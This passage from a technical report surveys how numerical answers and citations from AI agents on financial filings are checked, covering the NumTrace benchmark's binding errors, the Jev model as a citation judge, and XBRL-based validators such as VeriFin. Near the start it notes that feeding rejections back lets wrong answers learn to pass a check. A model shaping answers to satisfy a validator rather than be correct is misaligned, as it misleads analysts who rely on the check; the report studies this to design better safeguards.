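One of the two small models in that study gave 17 such answers in 72 tasks, so retrying could not have raised its score above 76.4%. The other gave nine, for a ceiling of 87.5%. By the same formula, Phi-4's ceiling on Filing-Evidence's answerable questions is 1 − 151/875, or about 83%. Raising the ceiling requires a better first answer or a better check.

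Feedback works well when passing the check means the answer is right. Handschuh and colleagues had a model write formal rules, then gave it the syntax errors to fix. When the error message named the fix, the first repair succeeded in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 5 of 10 for a vaguer message. Unlike a missing comma, which has only one fix, a missing number has at least two, and one of them leaves the answer wrong.

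Any pipeline that feeds rejections back to the model has this problem, because each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. Nandula allowed only one retry, so it is unknown how quickly errors would accumulate over more. A designer can limit the number of attempts, or apply a different check, not described in the feedback, to answers that pass on a retry. *FinVerify* is more cautious. Its validator discards any quotation that fails and abstains if the evidence it needs is then missing, which lowers coverage but avoids teaching the model how to pass the check.

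### Reasoning before answering

Letting the model reason first reduced passing errors for all five models that offer a reasoning mode, and the drop was statistically significant for four. GLM-4.6V-Flash reached the highest accuracy in this setup, 82.3%, up from 70.9%, while its passing errors fell from 110 to 61. For gpt-oss-20b, which cannot switch reasoning off, the comparison is between low and high effort. Unlike a retry, reasoning happens before any check, so it can prevent errors that the checker would have accepted.

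Qwen3.5-9B had the fewest passing errors, 16, but its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.6% with reasoning. It reached the limit of 8,192 tokens on 180 questions, and 88 of those runs ended without a usable answer. On the 699 answerable questions it finished, its accuracy was 85.1%, about the same as without reasoning (84.4%). A higher limit might recover much of the lost accuracy but would use more tokens. Reasoning already made the models generate between 8 and 67 times as many tokens per answer, whereas the four checks need only a text search.

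## Correct numbers attached to the wrong company, period or unit

Small models often take the wrong figure from the right line of a filing. Stronger models seldom do this with ordinary financial statements, but still make errors when a number's meaning depends on rules that do not appear beside it. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in October 2026 for three agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

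The benchmark has 540 questions over 2,163 documents, nearly all of them filings from EDGAR. The researchers froze their copy of the documents so that later amendments could not change the answers. Of the questions, 120 concern the financial statements of 30 large US companies, and 200 concern deferred executive pay at those companies. The other 220 concern Form 13F, a quarterly report in which large investment managers list their holdings.

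Each agent works through the same four stages:

1. Retrieval. The model writes up to six queries, and a keyword search returns the five best-matching chunks for each.
2. Extraction. The model quotes every line it needs and records the number's concept, company, period and unit.
3. Calculation. The model chooses a scale for each number and a formula for each answer, and ordinary software does the arithmetic.
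4. Writing. The model writes a short report with a citation after each number.

The models had no web access or other tools, and each agent answered each question once.

### Value, binding and support

A scoring program finds the numbers in the finished report, traces each to its cited source and gives three verdicts:

- *Value* passes if the digits match the source. For a calculated figure, the inputs must match and the arithmetic must be right. This verdict ignores scale, so a wrong unit counts against binding instead.
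- *Binding* passes if the number refers to what the claim states on all five dimensions: entity (the company, manager or person), concept, period, unit and scope. Scope separates, for example, one manager's holding from a whole group's.
- *Support* passes if the source backs both the number and its binding. The source must also be a primary filing that no later version has replaced.

A claim that passes on value but fails on binding has a binding error, which Zhu and colleagues call "right number, wrong account". They measure how common these errors are with a simple formula:

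binding error rate = (1/N) × Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ)

N is the number of scored claims. Vᵢ is 1 if claim i passes on value and 0 if it fails, and Bᵢ is the same for binding. The product is 1 only when the number is right and the binding is wrong. Here are five invented claims about Marlow Pumps:

| Claim | Cited line in the filing | V | B | V(1 − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue was $540 million | Revenue, three months to June 30: 540 (in millions) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
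| Second-quarter operating profit was $118 million | Operating profit, six months to June 30: 118 (in millions) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cash was $62,000 | Cash at June 30: 62 (in millions) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-quarter net income was $45 million | Net income, three months to June 30: 54 (in millions) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inventory was $120 million | Inventory at June 30: 120 (in millions) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rate of claims with the right value but the wrong binding is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5, or 40%. A validator that checked only values would therefore accept four of this memo's claims, two of them wrong. The rate equals the share of claims that pass on value (80%) minus the share that pass on both value and binding (40%). Subtracting the binding pass rate (60%) from the value pass rate would give 20%, because the net income claim has the right binding but the wrong digits. A benchmark must therefore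 record both verdicts for every claim.

### One firm's shares and a group's holding

One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive, a video game publisher, the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022, including shares reported by affiliated managers. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, but the correct total across three filers was 2,854,645.

The model copied 256 exactly from one affiliate's 13F, so the claim passes the value check. It fails the entity and scope checks because the row covers only that affiliate, and it fails the support check because the row does not establish the group's holding. Comparing the answer with the correct total would reveal the error but not whether the model had misread a digit, a unit or a company.

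The agents also made errors on the other three dimensions:

| Dimension | Agent | What it reported | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4,892 million as ExxonMobil's debt due within a year | $4,955 million, which includes $63 million of bank loans |
| Period | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $7,832 million as the current portion of Microsoft's long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026 | $9,227 million; the model used a first-quarter 10-Q |
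| Unit | Claude Opus 5.5 | "$0.54 million" from JPMorgan's deferred-pay table | $542; the model read dollars as thousands |

An analyst could easily miss these errors. The ExxonMobil figure is only 1.3% too low, and GPT-6 Astra made the same mistake. In the JPMorgan case, half a million dollars is a more believable amount of deferred pay than $542, so an analyst checking for plausibility might well choose the wrong figure.

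Binding errors also include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was asked how Jefferies' three largest holdings had changed in value, it subtracted two Alphabet figures correctly and reported a rise of $243.54 million. But it left out the largest holding, an S&P 500 index fund whose value had risen by $70.7 million.

A number can equal the correct answer and still have the wrong binding. One agent gave 50% as Apple's limit on deferred pay for fiscal 2022 but cited the fiscal 2024 document, which had the same limit. In 37 of the 374 binding errors that had a numerical reference answer, the number matched that answer, mostly because an agent had used the wrong year's document on deferred pay. Such a claim is true, but its citation does not support it, and the same mistake would produce a false claim if the limit differed between the two years.

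### Filing rules behind the errors

A manager must file Form 13F if it controls at least $100 million of certain securities, mainly US-traded shares. Before January 3, 2023, managers reported values in thousands of dollars, so a $5 million holding appeared as 5,000. Since then they have reported whole dollars, so the same holding appears as 5,000,000. The unit depends on when the manager files, not on the quarter the report covers, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026). A manager that corrected an early 2022 report in February 2023 had to use dollars, so two versions of the same quarter's report can have different units.

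The data gives software little sign of the change, because the SEC's *EDGAR Release 22.4.1* changed the unit of the "value" field but kept its name. Zhu and colleagues gave the agents 13F rows without units, so a model had to infer the unit from the filing date. If it missed the change, an unchanged holding would seem to have grown a thousandfold between the third and fourth quarters of 2022.

Managers do not always follow the rule. The SEC adopted the new unit in *Electronic Submission of Applications for Orders Under the Advisers Act* (2022), after its staff saw data errors from incorrect rounding. One commenter said many filers were already rounding to the nearest dollar. The SEC also publishes 13F data as filed and does not guarantee its accuracy (*Form 13F Data Sets*).

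A validator can check the unit by dividing a holding's reported value by its number of shares. Jefferies' report for the end of 2025 lists 781,593 Alphabet shares with a value of 245,263,869, which is about $314 a share if the value is in dollars but an implausible $314,000 if it is in thousands. For 13 combinations of manager and quarter in NumTrace, the share price implied a different unit from the rule. The reference answers follow the rule, so an agent that spotted a filer's mistake and corrected it could lose marks.

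The SEC's *Form 13F* (2022) has one box for an amendment that restates the whole report and another for one that adds new holdings. Suppose a manager reports 100,000 Marlow shares and then files a restatement with 120,000. The restatement replaces the original, so the manager held 120,000 shares, not 220,000. If the amendment instead adds a holding in another company, the original 100,000 Marlow shares still count. Software that ignores which box is checked can count shares twice or omit most of a portfolio.

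If two managers share control over the same securities and both must file, only one of them reports those securities. That manager gives a numbered list of the managers it reports for and enters the relevant number in Column 7 of each shared row. To total a group's holding, an agent has to find the affiliates' reports and add the rows that these numbers tie to the group. One report may omit most of the holding, as with Point72, while adding every row from every affiliate may count shares that do not belong in the total.

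The deferred-pay questions use a table in a company's proxy statement, the annual document that discloses executive pay. Item 402(i) of the SEC's disclosure rules requires the table, which covers deferred-pay plans that don't get the tax treatment of ordinary retirement plans. A company may have several such plans, so each balance belongs to a particular executive, plan and year.

Familiar words can also have a special meaning in this table. "Earnings" means any change in an executive's balance other than contributions, withdrawals and distributions, according to SEC guidance reproduced in PwC's *Section 125 Item 402 i*. It includes gains and losses on shares and does not refer to the company's profit. Companies may also omit a column that would be empty, and the correct answer is then "not reported" rather than a number from elsewhere.

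### Results by agent and type of question

The table gives each verdict as a percentage of scored claims. The last column is the binding error rate from the formula above.

| Documents | Agent | Scored claims | Value | Binding | Support | Binding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Claude Opus 5.5 | 338 | 98.5% | 98.2% | 96.2% | 1.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 280 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 0.7% |
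| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 335 | 91.6% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 5.4% |
| Deferred pay | Claude Opus 5.5 | 693 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 1.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 680 | 99.1% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 741 | 98.4% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 6.2% |
| Form 13F | Claude Opus 5.5 | 423 | 97.9% | 81.8% | 79.4% | 18.2% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 387 | 97.7% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 17.3% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 492 | 92.9% | 65.4% | 57.3% | 34.3% |
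| All | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 6.2% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 14.9% |

Most claims pass all three verdicts, and those that fail at least one usually have a binding error. Binding errors account for 81.8% of failing claims from Claude Opus 5.5 (90 of 110), 77.2% from GPT-6 Astra (71 of 92) and 67.5% from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (233 of 345).

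These shares depend partly on how the scorer defines errors. It counts a correct calculation on the wrong inputs as a concept error, although many people would call it a wrong answer. Without those cases, the shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54%, so binding errors remain the majority for all three agents.

The binding pass rate varies widely between types of question:

| Type of question | Questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
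|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements: debt | 9 | 95.8% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| Statements: earnings per share | 60 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Statements: long-term debt | 12 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 85.7% |
| Statements: fourth-quarter figures | 39 | 94.4% | 97.7% | 80.3% |
| Deferred pay: table entries | 87 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| Deferred pay: plan funding | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 58.8% |
| Deferred pay: limits | 50 | 95.6% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
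| Deferred pay: roll-forward of balances | 45 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| 13F: one manager's position | 60 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| 13F: three largest positions | 60 | 89.7% | 91.7% | 64.2% |
| 13F: change of unit | 40 | 92.7% | 97.8% | 79.3% |
| 13F: group totals | 60 | 48.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made no binding errors on questions about one manager's position, and few on questions about the change of unit. All three agents failed questions about group totals more often than they passed them. These questions make up 11% of the benchmark but account for 44% of the binding errors (172 of 394). In half of the 172, the agent gave a single filer's holding as the group's. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported Jennison Associates' 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the Prudential group's holding, when the group held 28,526,203.

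In 24 of the 60 group questions, no affiliate's shares counted in that quarter, so the lead manager's own holding was the correct total. An agent that never looked at an affiliate could therefore answer 40% of the questions correctly. The pass rates of 42% to 49% are not much better, though the comparison is rough because they count claims instead of questions.

### Where the errors first appear

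The scorer also records the first stage at which an agent's logged output disagrees with the reference answer. Zhu and colleagues do not report totals by stage, but in three of their worked examples (the errors about Point72, ExxonMobil's debt and Jefferies' holdings) the disagreement first appears at extraction, before the model has calculated or written anything.

The extraction prompt required the model to state each number's concept, entity and period. This did not prevent the errors, because the same model chose both the number and its labels. A separate check after extraction could still keep mislabeled numbers out of later calculations.

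However, extraction may not be the cause. The scorer assigns the stage label by testing extraction, calculation and writing, but not retrieval. If the search misses two of a group's three filings, the model can extract only one firm's shares, so the error first appears at extraction even though the search caused it.

### How reliable the scorer is

To check the scorer, the researchers drew 360 claims. For each agent, they chose 60 that had passed every verdict and 60 that had failed at least one. A financial analyst with seven years of equity research experience compared each claim with the filing. The analyst could see labels from two language models, which may have influenced some judgments.

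The analyst found that the agents copied numbers even more accurately than the scores indicated. The scorer had marked the values in 31 sampled claims as wrong, but the analyst judged 26 of them correct. With the sample weighted to represent all scored claims, the value pass rate was 99.7%.

By weighted estimates, about 20% of the claims the scorer failed on binding were correct, and about 5% of those it passed were wrong. Correcting both kinds of error lowers the overall binding pass rate from 90.6% to 88.0%, because far more claims pass than fail. The analyst found binding errors in 131 of the 152 sampled claims judged to have failed (86%), which supports the main result.

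The group totals may be worse than the scorer's results suggest. Of the 14 sampled group claims that passed the scorer's binding check, the analyst judged 11 wrong. Of the 59 that failed it, the analyst judged only one correct.

An earlier version of the scorer was much less reliable. The researchers examined 224 of Claude Opus 5.5's apparent failures and found that 172 were scoring errors, such as treating a refusal as a missing answer. Fixing the scorer raised the model's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its answers. A firm that builds its own validator should expect similar errors and have people inspect a sample of rejected claims before attributing the failures to the model.

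### Missing evidence and debatable definitions

The search often failed to find everything an agent needed. In a separate test with standard queries, six searches returning five chunks each retrieved all the necessary evidence for only 57% of the questions, and for only 10% of those about a portfolio's three largest positions. A model can hardly rank holdings it has not seen, so some of the 13F errors reflect the search software more than the model's understanding. An agent that could keep searching might do better.

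A model with incomplete evidence can abstain. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each declined to give about 17% to 18% of the requested answers, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declined 3.3%. DeepSeek's higher error rate may come partly from answering when the others would not.

Coverage also differs between the agents, which makes them harder to compare. The scorer could not judge 36.8% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's reports, 20.8% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's and 4.3% of GPT-6 Astra's, mostly because the cited source contained no number the researchers had labelled. The researchers do not rank the agents. On 13F questions, the difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is too small to distinguish from chance, although DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is clearly lower.

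The group results also come from only nine groups. When the researchers allowed for this, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5's binding pass rate was 29% to 68%. The evidence supports the conclusion that group totals are difficult for these agents, but it is too limited to give a precise failure rate.

The reference answers also depend on many choices. Of the 216 rules behind them, 22 come from an outside authority, such as the instructions for Form 13F, and the other 194 are the researchers' own. For example, in 9 of the 12 questions on long-term debt, they included the part due within a year, although the official XBRL definition does not specify this. An agent that left it out might be following a convention that many analysts would accept.

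A programmer who wrote new software from the written rules got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled answers. This shows that the rules are clear enough to follow, but not that they are correct. Accepting fewer alternative answers changed the binding pass rates by at most half a percentage point, but the researchers did not test different rules. The 13F results are less exposed to this problem than the debt results because the official instructions determine the unit, the effect of an amendment and the membership of a group.

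NumTrace also relies on bindings the researchers prepared in advance, which a firm would not have for a new question. Zhu and colleagues propose software that would release a number only after establishing its binding from XBRL data and filing rules, but they have not tested it.

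## Using a language model to judge citations

A firm that has no prepared bindings for a new question can ask a model to judge whether the cited evidence supports the claim. Unlike a text search, the model can in principle detect that a number comes from the wrong year. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, measured how much a model judge adds to simpler checks. They used Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe opened to early users in September 2026.

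Jev takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. It does the same job as an LLM judge, although TypeSafe says it is "neither small nor an LLM" and keeps its design secret (*Typed Decision Models*, 2026). *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GPT-6 Astra on 3,000 short answers with evidence attached. Jev matched the benchmark's labels 87.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 88.4%. On a mixed set of tasks, Jev cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 Astra cost $12. Jev trailed by 14 points in mathematics and 28 in logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the answer. Checking a citation mostly involves reading, so it should suit Jev better.

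### Three rules for 192 calculations

Xu and colleagues took 96 questions that each needed a single arithmetic operation from FinQA, a public set of questions about company reports. GPT-4.1-mini answered every question twice, which gave 192 calculation traces. Each trace contains two numbers, a pointer to the table cell or text behind each number, a quotation and the operation to perform. Ordinary software then did the arithmetic.

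Of the 192 traces, 170 produced the right answer, but 27 of those cited the wrong evidence. The right evidence was elsewhere in the same excerpt. Checking only the answers would have missed these errors. An assistant, apparently an AI model, labeled whether the cited evidence supported the answer, and people have not fully confirmed those labels.

The researchers compared three rules for accepting a trace:

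- *Exact quotation*: the quotation and the number must both match the text at the cited location.
- *Signed number*: the number must appear at the cited location with the same plus or minus sign, whatever the quotation says.
- *Jev*: the model's probability that the cited evidence supports the numbers, in the roles the question needs, must reach a cutoff.

All three also require that the calculation ran and that its unit label matches the one requested.

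| Rule | Accepted | Citation supports the numbers | Citation does not | Supported and answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 122 | 120 | 2 | 117 |
| Signed number | 154 | 151 | 2 | 141 |
| Jev, cutoff 0.5 | 159 | 152 | 6 | 143 |
| Jev, cutoff 0.8 | 146 | 145 | 1 | 142 |
| Jev, cutoff 0.9 | 126 | 125 | 1 | 123 |
| Jev, cutoff 0.95 | 87 | 87 | 0 | 87 |

The signed-number rule and Jev at 0.5 each accepted one further trace whose support was unclear.

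Exact quotation, signed-number matching and Jev at 0.8 each rejected all 27 traces that had the right answer but the wrong evidence. Exact quotation also rejected 33 traces with good citations. Signed-number matching accepted 31 of those without accepting any more bad citations, so most of the improvement came from dropping the quotation requirement, which can be done without a model.

At 0.8, Jev accepted only one more supported and correct trace than the signed-number rule did. On one question, it accepted two traces that the rule had rejected because GPT-4.1-mini used a negative benefit as a positive amount. On another, it rejected a valid trace that the rule had accepted. The gain was probably small because GPT-4.1-mini's bad citations mostly pointed to places where the number was missing, which a lookup can detect.

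Jev kept out more wrong answers than the signed-number rule. About 97% of the traces it accepted were supported and correct (142 of 146), compared with 92% under the signed-number rule (141 of 154). Seven of the ten traces that only the signed-number rule accepted had good citations but wrong answers. Jev scored these below 0.8 even though it was instructed not to reject a trace for faulty arithmetic alone. This helps an analyst who wants correct answers, but it means a low score does not always indicate a bad citation.

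### Moving the citation but keeping the number

A lookup can't detect a wrong citation if the cited cell happens to contain the right number. To test Jev on such cases, Xu and colleagues kept the question, the numbers and the arithmetic fixed, and moved one citation to another cell with the same value. The signed-number rule must give both versions the same result, and any difference in Jev's score comes from the new location.

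One question compares Intel's cumulative return in 2010 with that of the Dow Jones U.S. Technology Index. The trace divides 157 for Intel by 191 for the index, which gives 0.82. The index's row shows "$ 191" for both 2010 and 2011. If the citation pointed to the 2011 cell instead, the ratio would still be 0.82, but the evidence would be for the wrong year.

A judge that rejected every moved citation would get every case like Intel's right, so the researchers added controls in which both cells state the same fact. One control question is about a company's share repurchases in December 2012. The table lists 102,400 shares both as the total purchased and as the number purchased under publicly announced programmes. According to the report, the quarter's repurchases were part of such a programme, so either cell supports the claim.

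At a cutoff of 0.8, Jev withheld two of the six swaps to wrong evidence and accepted the other four, including some with a probability near 0.95. It also withheld two of the six valid alternatives. These counts are far too small to give an error rate, but they show that success on GPT-4.1-mini's own mistakes did not carry over to mistakes that a number check does not catch.

A judge that explains its verdict can make the same kind of error. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers moved legal citations to the wrong page, and GPT-5 accepted some of them. In about two-thirds of those cases, its explanation said that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. Software could catch many of these invented statements by searching the page for the words the judge attributes to it.

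### Column labels and 36 new pages

The four wrong citations that Jev accepted had each been moved to a different column in the same row. Qwen3.5-9B made the same mistake with Bank of America's filing. Jev made this mistake even though it had the whole table, including its headings. Xu and colleagues tried repeating the column's heading next to each citation, such as "2011" for the moved Intel citation.

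With the labels, Jev withheld all four wrong citations, giving them average probabilities between 0.12 and 0.62, and still accepted the originals. But the average for both of the valid alternatives in this test was 0.785, just under the cutoff.

The researchers had chosen these cases knowing that Jev failed on them, so they repeated the test with 36 questions on new pages. This time they built the traces from FinQA's worked solutions. An outside reviewer who did not see Jev's scores decided which citations were valid. In 15 pairs only the original citation was valid, in 19 both were, and in two neither was.

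| Jev at a cutoff of 0.8 | Without column labels | With column labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations accepted, out of 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Valid originals withheld in the same 15 pairs | 5 | 6 |
| Valid citations withheld in all pairs, out of 53 | 25 | 24 |

The labels removed both false accepts but led to one more lost original. The larger problem is that Jev withheld nearly half of the valid citations in the constructed traces, with or without labels, compared with only about 5% of those in GPT-4.1-mini's traces. The study does not establish why, but one possible reason is that GPT-4.1-mini's traces explained the choice of numbers and the constructed traces did not.

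The benefit of the labels is also uncertain. The outside reviewer disagreed with the assistant's labels on 8 of the 36 pairs, so even careful readers may differ over what counts as support. The judgment on one pair depended on whether issued and outstanding shares were interchangeable in that context. Excluding that pair, Jev handled both citations correctly in 8 of 14 pairs, with or without labels. Repeating the same request also changed Jev's probability by as much as 0.18, enough to reverse a decision near the cutoff.

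### What a probability of 0.8 means

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often citations are valid, so about 80% of the citations it rates at 0.8 should be valid. Jev's average probability on the natural traces was 79.8%, close to the 80.5% of citations that were valid. But it was under-confident in the largest group, 146 traces where its average probability was 94% and more than 99% of the citations were valid. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) also found that Jev was slightly under-confident when answering single yes/no questions.

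A high cutoff therefore rejects many good citations. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removed the one remaining bad citation but also 58 good ones. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 accepted seven more good citations and five more bad ones. The 0.8 cutoff only narrowly excluded all 27 traces with right answers and wrong evidence, since the highest probability among them was 0.79. The researchers had at least listed their cutoffs before running Jev, so they did not pick 0.8 to fit the result.

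If the probabilities are calibrated, the best cutoff depends on the cost of each kind of error:

cutoff = cost of a false accept ÷ (cost of a false accept + cost of losing a valid citation)

A cutoff of 0.8 therefore makes sense if a false accept is four times as harmful as a lost valid citation, since 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. An analyst who reviews whatever the judge withholds can restore a valid citation in a few minutes. In a system that trades automatically, a false accept could be far more than four times as harmful as a lost valid citation, and the cutoff should be higher.

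Few judges are calibrated well enough for a firm to use this formula directly. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) tested Jev and several other models on a related task, rating how relevant a passage is, and found that no model's raw probabilities matched human assessments. Li and colleagues found that the right cutoff also varies by task. They passed Jev's uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra and looked for the lowest cutoff that kept accuracy within half a point of using GPT-6 Astra alone. That cutoff was 0.8 for answers with evidence and 0.99 for hard reasoning problems. A firm needs to choose its cutoff using labelled citations from its own pipeline.

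Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a way to do this. For each possible cutoff, count the verdicts that it would accept and the errors among them, then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. Among the cutoffs whose limit is below the firm's target, choose the one that accepts the most. With no errors in n accepted verdicts, the 95% limit is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

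At a cutoff of 0.95, Jev accepted 87 cases without error, which gives an upper limit of 3.4% on its error rate. At 0.8, it made one error in 146 acceptances, and the general version of the formula gives a limit of 3.2%. The stricter cutoff therefore gives no better assurance, because it leaves fewer cases for estimating the error rate. Both limits are optimistic because the 192 traces include two answers to each question and so are not independent.

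The calculation also assumes that future errors will resemble those in the sample. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) set a cutoff that caught 90% of easy errors, in which the citation pointed to an unrelated part of the right paper. The same cutoff caught only 37% of harder errors, in which the passage was on topic but did not support the claim. A judge tuned only on GPT-4.1-mini's natural errors could do just as badly on a citation to Intel's 2011 column, so a firm's sample should include same-number swaps and valid alternatives.

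### Valid citations that judges reject

Other judges also often reject valid citations. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the PwC group that ran the 14-model study of links and support, tested eight language models as judges. Each model checked 624 pairs of claims and sources from a report that the researchers had seeded with errors. On average, the judges caught at least about 86% of even the subtlest types of altered claim. But depending on the model, they rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, yet the differences in overall accuracy on support were too small to distinguish from chance.

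A strict checker can make a good system look bad. Goo and colleagues ran five automatic checkers on the same scientific answers, and the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. In a comparison of three of these checkers, when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. A vendor's "unsupported" rate therefore means little unless the vendor names the checker and the cutoff for counting a citation as unsupported.

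### Adding debate or retrieval

Two systems are designed to improve on a single verdict. *CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) has models debate doubtful claims about the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank. It splits a question into claims and gives each kind of evidence a fixed weight. For an exact figure, a table cell counts 0.55, a calculated value 0.30, text 0.10 and a chart 0.05. If the total for a claim's evidence is under 0.75, one model drafts the claim and another challenges it, with up to two rounds of rebuttal. An LLM judge then accepts the claim only if it finds, with at least 0.5 confidence, that the evidence entails the claim.

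On 500 questions, CLAIR-Fin scored 0.889 for faithfulness, which measures how well the retrieved evidence supports the answers. Without debate it scored 0.770, slightly below a simple retrieval system's 0.780. The share of fully correct answers was 59.2% with debate and 52.4% without. Debate helped this system, but the researchers did not test whether using the same extra computation in another way, such as a fixed number of rounds for every doubtful claim, would have helped as much.

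The weights also depend on the kind of evidence, not on whether it comes from the right column. If CLAIR-Fin treated "second-quarter revenue rose 8%" as an exact figure, the weights for a table cell and a calculated growth rate would total 0.85. The claim would skip the debate even if both came from the six-month columns, and only the final judge could catch the error. Faria and colleagues set that judge's 0.5 cutoff by hand. They warn that the system uses the same judge at an earlier checkpoint, so a bias in it could go undetected at both stages.

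*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lets a model search inside scientific papers and request the sentences around a claim. GPT-4o on its own accepted no wrong citations, but it recognised only 16% to 17% of correct ones from abstracts and 36% to 38% from full texts. Using DeepSeek-R1, CiteGuard found the original source for 68.1% of 130 passages with a missing citation, compared with 69.2% for people. Finding a source is a different task from judging one, so these results do not show how many correct citations a CiteGuard-style judge would accept.

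In finance, retrieval might help most with valid alternatives. If a judge saw only the repurchase table, fetching the note about the announced programme would show that the two columns record the same purchases. Retrieval would help less with Intel's citation, because Jev already had the full table but had difficulty using it.

Giving a judge more material can also mislead it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to spot citations to internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Given only the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24. When the researchers added a register that wrongly listed the old standards as still in force, the model caught only one. Warning the judges that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four, but also brought back false alarms. Similarly, if a financial validator's list of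 amended filings omitted a restatement, the judge might approve figures that the company had already corrected.

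## Checking numbers against the data companies file

A language model that judges a citation has only the text it is given. A validator can check numbers more reliably against the XBRL data in a filing, where the company records each number's concept, period and unit. Two systems from 2026, VeriFin and FinVerify, check numerical answers this way. They reject wrong answers very well when the company has filed both the numbers and the formula that connects them, and less well otherwise.

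### Calculation relationships

A company tags the figures in its filing and also files a list of how they add up. *Herculean* (2026), a benchmark with an auditing task, defines these calculation relationships as weighted sums of related concepts for the same period and context. Each weight is +1 or −1. For example, gross profit is the sum of revenue, weighted +1, and cost of sales, weighted −1. For Apple's fiscal 2025, that gives 416,161 − 220,960 = 195,201 million dollars.

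These relationships are sums within one period, so they cannot define a ratio or a growth rate. A validator checking that Marlow Pumps' revenue rose 8% would need to get the formula from another source.

### How VeriFin checks an answer

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, treat the answer under test as untrusted, so neither the facts nor the formula in the check may come from it. The check has four steps:

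1. A language model reads the question and the retrieved passages, and proposes the inputs, periods, units and formula that the answer should depend on.
2. Software binds each input to a filed XBRL fact with the right concept, period and unit. It identifies the concept from the company's calculation relationships if possible, then from a prepared dictionary, and otherwise from the wording of the row labels. It uses the filed value even if the language model read a different one.
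3. Software approves the formula only if it comes from the question, the calculation relationships, a registry of standard financial metrics or a definition in the filing, in that order of preference.
4. Z3, a constraint solver, determines whether the facts, the formula and the answer can all be true together.

VeriFin accepts the answer if they can and rejects it if they cannot. It abstains if a fact or formula is missing or the solver reaches no result. The condition that the solver tests is:

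(x₁ = m₁) and … and (xₙ = mₙ) and (v̂ = f(x₁, …, xₙ)) and (|v̂ − v| ≤ τ)

Each x is an input, and each m is the value filed for it. The formula f gives the expected value v̂, and v is the model's answer. The rounding tolerance τ is half a unit in the last place that the filing reports.

Suppose we ask a model for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. Apple reported $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. Apple's calculation relationship adds the two, so v̂ = 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151. Apple reports in millions, so τ = 0.5. An answer of $62,151 million passes, and it matches the total in Apple's results release on Business Wire. An answer of $57,467 million, the 2024 figure, is off by $4,684 million and fails.

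By the same formula, "$62.2 billion" would also fail because it is off by $49 million, though most analysts would call it correct. The tolerance can even be too tight for exact answers. Each rounded input may be off by up to half a unit, so the sum of two can differ by one unit from the correctly rounded total. FinVerify's solver instead allows a difference of 0.01%, about $6 million for Apple, which allows for rounding but also accepts small real errors.

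When every input is fixed, the solver's test is little more than one subtraction. It is useful in practice because it lists the constraints that conflict, so an analyst can see why an answer failed. The hard part is matching the right facts to the right formula. If a language model misreads the question in the first step, the solver will work correctly but check the wrong calculation.

### What VeriFin accepted and rejected

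Hall and colleagues built a benchmark called XBRLFiling from calculation relationships in the 10-Ks of 28 US companies. It has 600 questions about 15 subtotals, such as operating expenses or current assets. The researchers removed the subtotal from the excerpt given to the answering model, so the model has to calculate it.

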